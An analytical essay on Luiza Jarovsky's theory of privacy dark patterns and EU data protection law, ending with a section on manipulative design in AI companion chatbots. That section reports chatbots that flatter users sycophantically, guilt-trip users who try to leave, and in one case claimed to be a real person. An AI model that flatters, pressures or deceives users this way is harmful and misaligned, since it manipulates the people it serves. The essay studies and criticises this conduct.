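# Luiza Jarovsky on dark patterns, manipulation and AI system design

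## What Jarovsky means by a dark pattern

Luiza Jarovsky is a lawyer and privacy scholar who studies how the design of websites, apps and, more recently, AI systems manipulates their users. According to Tel Aviv University's profile, *Luiza Jarovsky*, she took a law degree at the University of São Paulo and worked as a lawyer in the city for six years, mainly with startups. She then went to Tel Aviv for her master's and doctoral studies, where she researched privacy, dark patterns and fairness in data protection. She co-founded the AI, Tech and Privacy Academy. She also writes *Luiza's Newsletter*, which covers AI law and policy, and in it she counts manipulation among the many problems that AI governance must address. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, put its readership at more than 92,000 subscribers in mid-2026.

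A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks or manipulates users into acting against their own interests. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 and set up a website to collect examples, which he described as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a literature review, cites one study that found at least one dark pattern in 297 of 300 consent notices on Scandinavian and English news sites, and another that found them in more than half of the cookie banners on 1,000 popular websites in the EU. The studies differ both in their samples and in what they count as a dark pattern. The review compares 19 definitions, and no single element appears in all of them.

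Jarovsky's subject is narrower than Brignull's. She studies designs meant to obtain personal data, rather than those meant to obtain money, such as a shop adding an extra item to the basket. In *Dark Patterns in Personal Data Collection* (2022), she tries to define and classify these designs precisely enough for European data protection law to cover them.

### The definition and its test

Jarovsky defines a dark pattern as "user interface design choices that manipulate the data subject's decision-making process" in ways that harm that person's privacy and benefit the service provider. "Data subject" is the legal term for the person the data describe. The "controller" is whoever decides how to use the data, usually the company.

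For Jarovsky, a dark pattern has to manipulate people through an interface, on a website or in an app. She knows that advertising and AI can manipulate people too, but leaves both aside here. She picked the word "choices" deliberately, because a settings page looks neutral even though somebody with professional knowledge of how people behave arranged it.

Jarovsky takes her definition of manipulation from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019). *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. On this account, manipulation works only while its target doesn't notice it, whereas persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which takes away options, usually happen in the open.

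Jarovsky uses two theories of privacy to define detriment to privacy. Alan Westin's 1967 theory treats privacy as people's control over when, how and to what extent others learn about them. This is of limited help when people's ability to decide is itself under attack, so she adds Ruth Gavison's 1980 view that privacy depends on how accessible we are to others, through what they know about us, their physical access to us and the attention they pay us. With both theories, she can count extra data sharing and any interference with a decision about privacy as harms, whether the data are medical records or social media posts.

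The provider benefits from the outcome, which is more data and fewer questions from users about it. Jarovsky's definition requires both harm to users and benefit to the provider, which makes it stricter on this point than most. Of the definitions in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, four mention a benefit to the service, four others mention harm to users, and none of the eight mentions both.

Dark patterns also need to be distinguished from nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the jurist Cass Sunstein coined the word for any arrangement of choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives, such as putting fruit at eye level instead of banning junk food. Jarovsky dislikes nudges because they rely on the same biases as dark patterns. She thinks the usual defence, that people can still choose otherwise, is weak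 because a nudge that works leaves little room for reflection.

Jarovsky calls a design a dark pattern only if it is both manipulative and malicious, because she does not want the term to cover every nudge. A design that is only manipulative is "morally problematic" but not a dark pattern. The dictionary defines "malicious" as intending to harm or upset, but she extends it to any design that makes a person worse off, even if the individual designer meant no harm. She justifies this by the power designers have over users. Designers have systematic techniques for influencing people, often without their noticing, and almost the only defence users have is to stop using online services. She therefore holds designers "objectively responsible" for what they make.

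### How biases do the work

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement. This makes the error predictable, so a designer can plan a screen around it. Jarovsky lists eleven biases and matches each to a privacy setting, a prompt or a practice of social networks.

The default effect is the simplest. People choose an option more often when it is the default, partly because keeping it takes no effort and partly because it looks like the provider's recommendation. A company that wants users' data can therefore turn sharing on by default. Framing influences a choice through the way it is described. People see yoghurt labelled 99% fat-free as healthier than the same yoghurt labelled 1% fat. Similarly, a prompt to turn on face identification can emphasise the feature's novelty and mention the loss of privacy only in passing.

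Hyperbolic discounting is the tendency to choose a smaller reward over a larger, later one when the smaller reward is immediate. Someone may prefer $100 in thirteen months to $50 in twelve, yet take $50 today over $100 next month. In the same way, people click "I accept" to use a service now, despite a loss of privacy that may come years later.

Loss aversion fits less well. People feel a loss more strongly than an equivalent gain, so they want more money to disclose a piece of information than they would pay to regain control of it. That would seem to make them guard their data, and Jarovsky describes no design that uses the bias to get people to disclose it instead. The closest example is one of her opening stories, in which Bob unticks the marketing boxes on a newspaper's sign-up form, then ticks them again when a banner warns him that some functions may not work well. He is afraid of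 losing the service. In a later revision of *Dark Patterns in Personal Data Collection*, from 2024 or after, she cuts the list to six biases and leaves out loss aversion.

Experiments support Jarovsky's account of the effect of dark patterns but are less clear about the mechanism. Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019) found that mild dark patterns doubled sign-ups for a dubious service and aggressive ones quadrupled them. The University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* (2026) describes a newer experiment on consent to data collection, in which Marshini Chetty, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler watched more than 1,500 people sign up for an invented streaming service. A control group saw a plain request for permission to collect data. Other groups saw a highlighted "accept" button, faced extra hurdles to refusing, or got repeated requests after they had refused.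 These designs significantly raised consent to personalised advertising, even among people the researchers had told to put privacy first, although that instruction gave them some protection.

This is good evidence against the reply that forewarned users can look after themselves, but it does not show that bias was involved every time. Hurdles take effort to get past, and a rational person with other things to do may decide that refusing is not worth it. Susan, another of Jarovsky's characters, clicks "accept all" because her eyesight is poor and switching off dozens of trackers one by one would take too long, and that part of her decision involves no obvious error of judgement.

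### From contract law to four categories

Jarovsky collected her examples from Brignull's website and its Twitter account, a Tumblr page of buttons that shame the user, academic papers, and reports by the Norwegian Consumer Council and France's data protection authority, CNIL. To sort them, she wanted a theory of how decisions go wrong, and she found one in contract law, where a party can escape an agreement because of how the other side obtained it. The EU has no single civil code, so she used the Principles of European Contract Law, a model set of rules drawn up by scholars. Four of its grounds for escaping a contract concern how a party came to decide, and she made each one a category of dark pattern.

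| Defect of consent | Category | What the design does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Pressure | Makes extra data the price of using the service | A photo app that refuses to run without access to microphone, contacts and GPS; a refusal button that reads "no, I do not like offers, I prefer paying a higher price" |
| Excessive benefit or unfair advantage | Hinder | Delays, hides or complicates protective choices | A cookie banner with "accept all" and no "reject all"; account deletion only by telephone |
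| Mistake | Mislead | Confuses people through wording, colour or layout | "Do not share my data with third parties", with the answers "yes" and "no"; a padlock beside an invasive option |
| Fraud | Misrepresent | Gives people false facts | A notice that the law requires certain data when it does not; a promise of better service when the data make no difference |

Some rows match their contract-law sources less closely than others. Under the Principles, a threat must be imminent and serious, and it does not count if the victim had a reasonable alternative. Jarovsky concedes that pressure is softer and relies on the extreme imbalance between company and user to make up the difference. "Hinder" is even further from its source. The contract rule concerns a party who knows that the other is dependent, inexperienced or in urgent need and exploits this for a grossly unfair gain, whereas a banner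 with no "reject all" button obstructs experts and novices alike. The remaining parallel is the idea that the controller uses its greater knowledge and its skilled designers against the user.

Still, when a design matches a recognised defect of consent, the borrowing gives Jarovsky an existing legal reason to doubt the resulting agreement, which the two official schemes don't provide. How far that doubt matters in EU law is a separate question. The Norwegian Consumer Council sorts dark patterns by technique, under five headings: default settings, ease, framing, rewards and punishment, and forced action and timing. Most of these fit Jarovsky's categories, but a plain falsehood about what the law requires has no obvious place under the Council's headings. She objects that the scheme omits some dark patterns and leaves out both the biases and the effect on the user.

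CNIL's typology is broader, with 18 examples. It groups designs under the verbs enjoy, seduce, lure, complicate and ban, and separately by effect, such as influencing consent or creating friction around data protection. Jarovsky credits it with widening her thinking but sets it aside because it is not organized by how a decision is impaired. That seems a little unfair to CNIL, since its list of effects partly covers this. In the later revision, she reports that the European Commission and the OECD both cited her own scheme approvingly in 2022.

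### Charlie's videos

Charlie, who is shy, joins an app for short funny videos. He adds no friends so he can practise in secret, and spends hours recording dances. The app shares every video publicly by default and lets anyone download it. That night an influencer reposts one of his clips with an offensive hashtag, hundreds of strangers join in, and Charlie becomes a meme.

The design choice here is the default setting. It was to Charlie's detriment on either theory of privacy, since he did not determine who would see him and far more people gained access to him than he wanted. Jarovsky does not state the provider's benefit, but an app with more public videos has more to show its audience. Malice, in her extended sense, follows from the harm, whatever the designers intended. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What are Dark Patterns?* (2021), she explains that an invasive default exploits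 the default effect and belongs under "hinder" because it makes the protective alternative harder to adopt.

That classification is open to question. The default effect concerns people who leave a setting alone, but Charlie takes a precaution, which fails because he wrongly believes that an account without friends has no audience. The contract rule on mistake covers a party who knew, or ought to have known, of the other's error and left it uncorrected in bad faith. That rule fits the app company fairly well, and applying it would move the case to "mislead". The same default probably hinders some users and misleads others. If so, the categories classify how a design affects a particular person more than they classify the design itself.

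### Intention, secrecy and who counts as worse off

Suppose the developers of Charlie's app made videos public only because other apps did. Then nobody set out to exploit a weakness in how he makes decisions, so there was no manipulation under the definition Jarovsky borrows. Her test for a dark pattern requires both manipulation and malice, so there was no dark pattern either, despite what she writes about responsibility without intent.

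One repair is to require that the designer intend to steer the decision, but not that they intend harm. Jarovsky leans this way in a footnote, where she says that "malicious" assumes an intention to harm and "manipulative" does not necessarily assume harm. This repair covers the common case of a company that wants more sharing and gives no thought to who gets hurt. It does not cover Alice's social network, which scatters its privacy controls across four menus. Menus like that can accumulate over years without a plan, yet Jarovsky's list includes "difficult settings" with no condition about purpose.

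The word "covertly" causes more trouble. For Susser and colleagues, an influence is covert when its targets are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. The button about "paying a higher price" and the photo app that demands the microphone both hide very little, and the app's demand is closer to what they call coercion. Much of the pressure category therefore falls outside the definition of manipulation that Jarovsky adopts. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* finds the same mismatch in work that defines dark patterns as tricks and then lists designs that are often entirely transparent. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who openly guilt-trips others has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, but this explanation is strained for a button that works only if the user reads it.

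Other conceptions of manipulation would serve Jarovsky better. She quotes one in a footnote from Sunstein, who calls a design manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. That definition requires neither secrecy nor intent. Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence and is sometimes overt. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* develops a related idea, that the influence has to be non-accidental but need not be intentional, and that what a system optimises for can determine whether its influence qualifies. On that view, a company that keeps whichever banner collects the most consents, without asking why it works, could be manipulating people, and so could a recommender system or a generative AI model with no intentions of its own. This is close to what Jarovsky seems to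 want from objective responsibility.

Jarovsky's later revision only partly resolves the problem of intent. She drops "malicious" and asks whether a design has "as an objective goal" to leave people worse off in privacy terms, but she still defines manipulation as intentional and covert. She also quotes the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, which resolves the problem more simply by describing dark patterns as distorting people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

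The revision deals better with a puzzle about what "worse off" means. In 2022 Jarovsky calls any design that makes a person worse off malicious, but she exempts designs that nudge people to eat less or to protect their privacy, even when these leave someone worse off by that person's own preferences. Such a nudge is manipulative, so by her own test it should be a dark pattern. The two statements are consistent only if "worse off" is measured by something other than the user's wishes. In the revision, she measures it by whether the person ends up with less privacy protection. Under this definition, a private default that holds back someone who wants to post publicly is not a dark pattern.

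This helps regulators, because it is easier to establish that a screen makes people share more data than to establish what they would have wanted. But it departs from Brignull, whose victims did things they did not mean to do, and it fits poorly with Westin's view that people determine for themselves how much others know about them. Jarovsky acknowledges part of the problem, noting that protective nudges can do harm because they assume what is good for people without consulting them. Susser and colleagues give that worry more weight. They think placing fruit at eye level is plausibly manipulative, and add that a greater benefit may justify the harm. A hidden push towards privacy could likewise be treated as manipulation that its designer has to justify to the people it steers.

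## Why Jarovsky finds data protection law inadequate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, does not mention dark patterns. In her 2022 paper, Jarovsky argues that they are still incompatible with its rules on consent, but that authorities have no reliable way to identify and stop them.

### Consent

Jarovsky argues that most of the GDPR's principles, such as using data only for stated purposes and keeping it no longer than necessary, concern data that a company already holds. Dark patterns work earlier, on the screen where people decide whether to hand over their data. She calls this earlier stage the "pre-processing phase" and considers it "practically unregulated".

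That claim is too broad, because Article 4 of the GDPR counts collection as a form of processing, so the principles apply to a sign-up screen as well as to a database. One of Jarovsky's own examples, an account that users can delete only by telephone, affects them long after they first hand over their data. It is still fair to complain that the GDPR's detailed duties have little to do with how a screen may steer people.

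Under Article 6, a company needs one of six lawful grounds to process personal data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or its own legitimate interests. Jarovsky argues that only consent depends on the person's decision, so it is the only ground a dark pattern can undermine. Contract seems to be a partial exception, since people also decide whether to enter a contract, and a design can push them into one.

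Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Jarovsky gives three reasons why consent obtained through a dark pattern is not freely given:

- People have no genuine choice when a designer influences them in ways they don't notice.
- There is a clear imbalance between the parties, because the company employs people who understand biases and most users have never heard of them.
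- Some designs make consent the price of a service that doesn't need the data, as when a shop won't complete a sale until the customer agrees to marketing emails.

The third reason is the strongest because Article 7(4) directly addresses this kind of consent. The second is too broad. The recital she relies on mainly concerns public authorities, and if employing skilled designers created a clear imbalance, hardly any large company could rely on consent.

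The "informed" condition is less useful to Jarovsky because it requires people to know, at a minimum, who is collecting their data and why. A company can state both facts in a notice that few people read and then manipulate users on the next screen.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has since narrowed this gap considerably. Under its *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023), a deceptive design breaches the fairness principle even if the company complies with every other principle, so a complete privacy notice is no defence. Refusal should also be the default, requiring no action or being as simple as acceptance, so a social network could not use the "accept all" banner from Susan's example.

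Jarovsky's model for reform was California's privacy law. As amended by the California Privacy Rights Act, it provides that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". It defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on people's autonomy or choice, so nobody has to prove what the designer intended. She believed this was the first data protection law with such a rule, and expected it to have influence well beyond the state because so many technology companies are headquartered there. She also called it only a first step, since someone still has to decide which designs qualify. The rule applies less often in California than it would in Europe, because Californian companies can collect most data without asking for consent.

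### Data protection by design

Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the planning stage, but Jarovsky finds it too general to be useful. The measures it mentions, such as collecting less data or replacing names with codes, mostly reduce harm in later processing, and it doesn't specify what a consent screen may look like. She suspects that more specific standards would conflict with the idea behind the article, which is meant to suit any technology.

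This is the weakest step in her argument, because she quotes only the first paragraph of Article 25. The second paragraph requires companies to process by default only the data they need for each purpose. It also forbids defaults that make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention, which is very close to what happened to Charlie's videos.

Ireland's data protection authority applied the paragraph to a similar case in September 2023, when it fined TikTok €345 million. TikTok had made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default, which the authority found breached Article 25. On the EDPB's instructions, it also found that pop-ups steering these users towards public settings breached the fairness principle. TikTok challenged the decision in court. Jarovsky's criticism is stronger for designs that work through wording, such as a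 button that shames people for refusing, because Article 25 offers much less protection against them.

### Fairness

The GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly but leaves fairness undefined, unlike its other principles. Jarovsky still rests her hopes on fairness because of the difficulties of regulating dark patterns, which she lists in her 2021 explainer for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Dark patterns take many forms, detailed rules could block useful features, and new designs soon make any list out of date. A general principle avoids these problems because it concerns how a company treats people, whatever technique it uses.

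Jarovsky defines fairness using guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which she divides into four requirements. A company handles data fairly if it respects people's reasonable expectations, does not cause them unjustified harm, does not deceive or mislead them when it obtains the data, and considers how its use of the data affects their interests, individually and as a group. Jarovsky argues that dark patterns fail all four. The third is the most relevant to her argument because it applies when the data is collected.

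However, some designs in her own classification don't fail every part, such as the photo app that requires microphone access, which deceives nobody. She also concedes that the British reading is philosophical and may have no firm basis in the text of the GDPR, and since the UK has left the EU, it doesn't bind EU authorities.

Jarovsky writes that official documents from EU supervisors do not clarify what fairness means, but the EDPB had adopted guidance in October 2020 that did so in some detail and would have been a better source for her. The elements of fairness in that guidance include autonomy, reasonable expectations, a balance of power, and information and options presented without "deceptive or manipulative language or design". The EDPB repeats these elements in its 2023 guidelines and gives fairness an "umbrella function" over all deceptive designs, roughly the role Jarovsky wanted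 for it.

Jarovsky was probably not the source of this. She submitted the paper to the consultation on the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2022 on Dark patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2022), and the consultation page lists her among those who replied. By then the Board had already published its draft, and its account of fairness was older still. The final text also sorts designs into six categories of its own, such as "overloading" and "obstructing", rather than her four.

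The guidelines nevertheless address much of her complaint that nobody has defined fairness or dark patterns in data protection law. They formally cover only social media, although the Board accepts that similar designs elsewhere may also infringe people's rights. Bob could therefore cite them only by analogy, because his problem was with a newspaper's sign-up form. The guidelines also interpret the GDPR without changing it, and authorities still have to assess designs case by case.

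### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU has also passed the explicit ban that Jarovsky found missing from the GDPR. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

But the ban does not cover practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. The EDPB addressed the boundary in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which it put out for consultation. According to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *IT and data*, a design falls under the GDPR if it involves processing personal data and influences what users do about that processing. A banner that pushes people to accept tracking meets both conditions, but a false "almost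 sold out" message shown to every visitor may meet neither.

Because of the exclusion, the GDPR still governs most of Jarovsky's examples. Herbiet (2025), in *Dark Patterns and Privacy Rights in the Digital Age*, likewise finds that the overlap and the reliance on guidelines that did not yet exist limit the new ban. The Act supports Jarovsky's argument mainly by showing that legislators can prohibit manipulative design in general terms, without listing every technique.

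### Better rules or better enforcement

Many privacy campaigners think the GDPR is already strong enough. The Austrian group noyb, replying to the same consultation as Jarovsky, assumed that existing law can apply to dark patterns and welcomed guidance on how they "can violate the GDPR". EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the Board's later statement that most deceptive designs involving personal data are already "generally unlawful". EDRi wants the European Commission to make member states meet their GDPR obligations, but it also supports broader rules on deceptive and addictive design.

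Herbiet cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern on nearly 97% of the most popular websites and apps among EU consumers, four years after the GDPR took effect. This does not settle whether data protection law is inadequate, because the figure includes designs that have nothing to do with personal data, and either weak rules or weak enforcement would explain it.

Cases where an authority acts are more informative. In September 2025, CNIL fined Google €325 million, partly because its account set-up steered people towards cookies for personalised advertising, which made their consent invalid. This fine and the TikTok decision suggest that authorities can act against manipulative design under existing law, at least when the company is large and the design is blatant.

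Other enforcement figures are less informative. PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* puts 2025 GDPR fines at €1.15 billion, but that total covers breaches of every kind. According to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, the regulator fined two companies in the FNAC group €7 million in October 2026 because their shopping app tracked people without their consent. This was a simpler case under French cookie rules, with no manipulated choice to assess, but it still took more than two and a half years from inspection to fine. Lechevalier (2024), in *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns*, blames the gaps in regulation partly on lawmakers' poor understanding of dark patterns and partly on regulators' limited capacity, and concludes that designers have to be part of the solution. Jarovsky's definition and categories could help lawmakers understand dark patterns, but they would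 not increase regulators' capacity.

*'Dark patterns'*, a chapter in a volume edited by Kosta, Leenes and Kamara, agrees with Jarovsky that uncertainty about fairness weakens the GDPR, but finds the concept of fairness far more developed in consumer law. The directive on unfair commercial practices defines unfairness and lists practices that are always unfair. Jarovsky mentions both features but does not consider using the directive. The chapter recommends combining data protection law with consumer law, and it expresses more hope than she does for data protection by design.

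That approach seems sounder, since the same screen often collects both money and data. But consumer law also has gaps. A review found the existing consumer laws incomplete and uncertain on digital practices, so the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, includes specific rules on dark patterns.

### Homo manipulable

All these complaints rest on Jarovsky's view that data protection law should assume Homo manipulable, a person with cognitive biases whom others can exploit. She prefers this to Homo economicus, economists' traditional model of a person who has settled preferences and acts on them consistently. She thinks companies will exploit people unless the law stops them, because more data means more advertising revenue. Other safeguards in the GDPR don't reassure her, since a company that obtains too much data at the outset already has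 an advantage.

Jarovsky had made a similar argument in a 2021 article about Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD. She wrote that the law emphasises people's autonomy without protecting them from common manipulative techniques, and that data protection laws tacitly endorse an outdated model of how people decide. Her criticism therefore applies beyond the EU. If she is right, the problem is that these laws rely on individual choice, which better drafting alone would not fix.

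The GDPR makes more allowance for irrational behaviour than this criticism suggests. It does not accept pre-ticked boxes as consent, a rule that would be unnecessary if everyone behaved like Homo economicus and unticked them. In its guidelines, the EDPB also states that deceptive design usually works through cognitive biases. In consumer law, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair the decisions of even the "average consumer", whom the law presumes to be reasonably observant and circumspect. Courts and regulators have therefore partly accepted the idea of Homo manipulable, though the GDPR has not been rewritten around it.

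A law that treats everyone as easily manipulated could be paternalistic, because officials may start deciding what is good for people. A narrower approach would reserve extra protection for groups such as children. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also calls for special attention to vulnerable consumers. Jarovsky would reply that the biases she describes affect everybody.

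Jarovsky had already considered paternalism in a 2018 article on improving consent, whose abstract appears in Tel Aviv University's *New Paper by Luiza Jarovsky*. She attributes the failure of online consent to people's cognitive limits, too much information, too little information, a lack of means to intervene and a lack of free choice. She would require anyone who wants to protect people from these problems to keep their goals and actions transparent and open to legal challenge, and not to manipulate people or interfere with their capacity to decide for themselves.

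A rule requiring a "reject all" button as prominent as "accept all" passes easily, because it removes an obstacle and leaves the decision to the user. Private defaults are harder to justify, because they work through the same default effect as Charlie's public one and, on a strict reading of the last condition, interfere with his decision. But every app has to start with some setting, so no default could pass on that reading. The condition is workable only if it allows defaults that people know about and can easily change. Most of what Jarovsky asks for in 2022 would then not count as paternalistic, since she wants to protect people's choices about their data and does not propose to abolish consent.

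## Human-like chatbots as manipulative design

In her 2022 paper, Jarovsky covers AI only in a footnote. She mentions "discussions on manipulative artificial intelligence", says someone could use such AI to deceive people or get around their privacy choices, and refers readers to a forecast of how criminals might exploit AI. The paper's examples are banners, menus and buttons that a designer laid out in advance. ChatGPT appeared later that year. AI companions are chatbots that companies build or sell as friends, partners or confidants. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that, by 2025, 52% of American teenagers were using them at least a few times a month.

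Jarovsky has since discussed AI-related manipulation with the legal scholars Cristiana Santos and Woodrow Hartzog in *Tackling Dark Patterns and Online Manipulation in 2024*, an episode of her podcast. They also discussed how difficult it is to identify and document manipulation online. Her newsletter's description lists manipulation, dependency and impersonation among the problems AI raises. She has also continued to write about data collection, asking in *When Generative AI, copyright, and privacy meet*, an issue of the newsletter, whether Meta's "link history" feature was "a privacy trick".

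Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, credits Jarovsky with a more specific list of four features: persistent memory, human-like empathy, agreeability and engagement loops. The account below of how each feature could steer someone comes from other research and from inference, not from Jarovsky.

### From screens to conversations

*AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, locates the deception in a chatbot's human-like replies rather than in the elements of an interface. Regulators therefore need different evidence. A screenshot can document a cookie banner because most visitors see much the same one. A chatbot's replies are not written in advance and vary with the user, the history of the conversation and chance, so an investigator has to sample many conversations and estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

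In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, draws on earlier literature to identify 37 dark patterns that are possible and relevant in chatbots. It sorts them into five groups: exploiting data and memory, presenting information in misleading ways, undermining people's autonomy to keep them engaged, creating a false social or emotional connection, and pushing people to pay. Only the first group is mainly about personal data, so CDT's subject is much wider than Jarovsky's was in 2022. Because the list covers possible patterns, it doesn't show how common any of them is.

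*AI Companions* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports 276 dark patterns in five of the most popular companion apps. It also reports 171 instances of anthropomorphic design, which gives an AI system human traits such as a name, a voice or apparent feelings. The lab thinks the apps probably combine these features to keep users engaged, draw out personal disclosures and sell paid features. The average of 55 dark patterns per app is striking, but it depends heavily on what the lab counted as a separate instance, and it does not measure how many users changed their behaviour as a result.

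### How the four features could steer people

A language model retains nothing between conversations, so companies give it a memory by storing past messages, or notes on them, and adding the relevant ones to its input in later conversations. A companion chatbot can then ask how yesterday's job interview went, which is pleasant but also encourages the user to disclose more. The stored history also makes leaving harder, because another app would not have it. Some of that reluctance is rational, since starting again takes effort, but loss aversion may also keep people with an app they would not choose if they were new to both. Jarovsky had no convincing example of a design that used this bias to collect data, and persistent memory may be one. An experiment that switched memory on for some users and off for others could test this.

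Human-like empathy relies on reciprocity. When a friend confides in us, we tend to confide in return, and a chatbot that describes its own worries can prompt the same response even though it risks nothing. The user feels that they are confiding in another person, while the company keeps a record of their secrets. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika to find out what they share with it and what harm they report. Such posts can reveal kinds of harm but not how often they occur, because people who write about an app on Reddit are not a random sample of its users.

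Researchers call agreeability sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

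That last result helps explain how flattery can arise without anyone planning it. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. CDT also accepts that dark patterns in chatbots may emerge from a system's behaviour without any intent to deceive. Such cases fit Jarovsky's borrowed definition of manipulation, which requires intention, even less well than menus that accumulate over the years. They fit better with her idea that designers are objectively responsible for what they make, because a company can measure flattery before deciding whether to release a model.

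An engagement loop gives users a reason to send one more message or come back tomorrow, such as a question at the end of every reply or a notification that the companion misses them. Restraint bias, from Jarovsky's 2022 list, is relevant here. People overestimate their impulse control, so they expose themselves to temptations they then fail to resist. She applied it to social networks, where peer pressure, repeated requests for data and the risk of addiction combine. A companion chatbot can exert similar pressure by appearing to want the user's company.

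Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the moment when such a loop matters most, when the user tries to leave. They analysed 1,200 farewells across six companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon;
- hinting at something the user will miss, such as a new selfie;
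- claiming that the companion needs the user and will suffer;
- pressing the user for an explanation;
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye;
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

One of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companies can evidently build companion apps that don't try to stop users from leaving.

The team then reproduced the tactics in controlled chats with about 3,300 American adults. According to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), people stayed longer, exchanged more messages and used more words, with engagement after the goodbye rising up to 14-fold. That was the largest effect, and because people normally send very little after saying goodbye, 14 times as much can still be a short exchange. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment,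 which makes it hard to argue that the apps were just giving users more of what they liked. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them to lengthen conversations may lose customers.

### Jarovsky's categories in a conversation

Jarovsky devised her four categories for screens. Applying them to conversations is not her own step, but they transfer fairly easily.

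A chatbot misrepresents when it states a falsehood, most seriously when it claims to be human. Reuters reported in 2025 that Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey, died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was real and given him an address. A companion chatbot can also mislead without lying. For example, "You can tell me anything" suggests a confidence between friends and does not remind the user that a company is storing the answer.

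Pressure would cover a companion chatbot that says "I thought we trusted each other" when a user refuses to share a photo. This is like the button that makes shoppers say they prefer higher prices, except that the reproach seems to come from someone the user cares about. Hindering might cover a chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user asks how to delete old chats.

"Hinder" fits companions better than it fitted cookie banners, because the contract rule behind it also protects a party who "had a relationship of trust with the other party". Few people form such a relationship through a cookie banner, but someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may well have one. A court would still have to decide whether that person trusts the company or only the character it created. A company that advertises a caring friend would struggle to argue that it did not expect anyone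 to rely on the friendship.

The farewell tactics are harder to classify because Jarovsky's definition requires harm to privacy. Longer conversations produce more data, but the tactics De Freitas's team found are meant to keep people talking, and the data may be incidental. In 2022 Jarovsky acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as a bad outcome, and one of her grey areas was a design that makes people spend more time online with others. A manipulative farewell is a dark pattern in Brignull's broader sense, since it gets people to do something they did not mean to do. To classify it as a privacy dark pattern, Jarovsky would need to show that the user gave up information as a result, or widen her definition to cover attention and emotional dependence.

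### Attachment, benefit and harm

How much this matters depends partly on how strongly people become attached. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers found that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Instead, they describe a wide range of involvement.

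This is a good reason not to describe ordinary users as addicts, but the lack of proof in 12 studies does not show that attachment never happens. If "dependency" on Jarovsky's list of AI problems means a clinical condition, the review weakens that claim considerably. Her account of dark patterns does not depend on users having a clinical condition. Cookie banners manipulate people without addicting them, and a chatbot's guilt-inducing farewell can keep a casual user online for ten minutes.

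*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* takes a more worried view, but acknowledges that its argument is speculative. It traces possible causes and effects of traits such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship and a companion's apparent separation anxiety. Human friendships can fade or break up, and friends have other things to do, whereas a companion is always available and the company usually earns nothing when the user moves on. The farewell study supports part of this reasoning by showing that many apps express distress at parting and that this changes users' behaviour in the short term. Longer studies are needed to find out whether repeated exposure makes people dependent.

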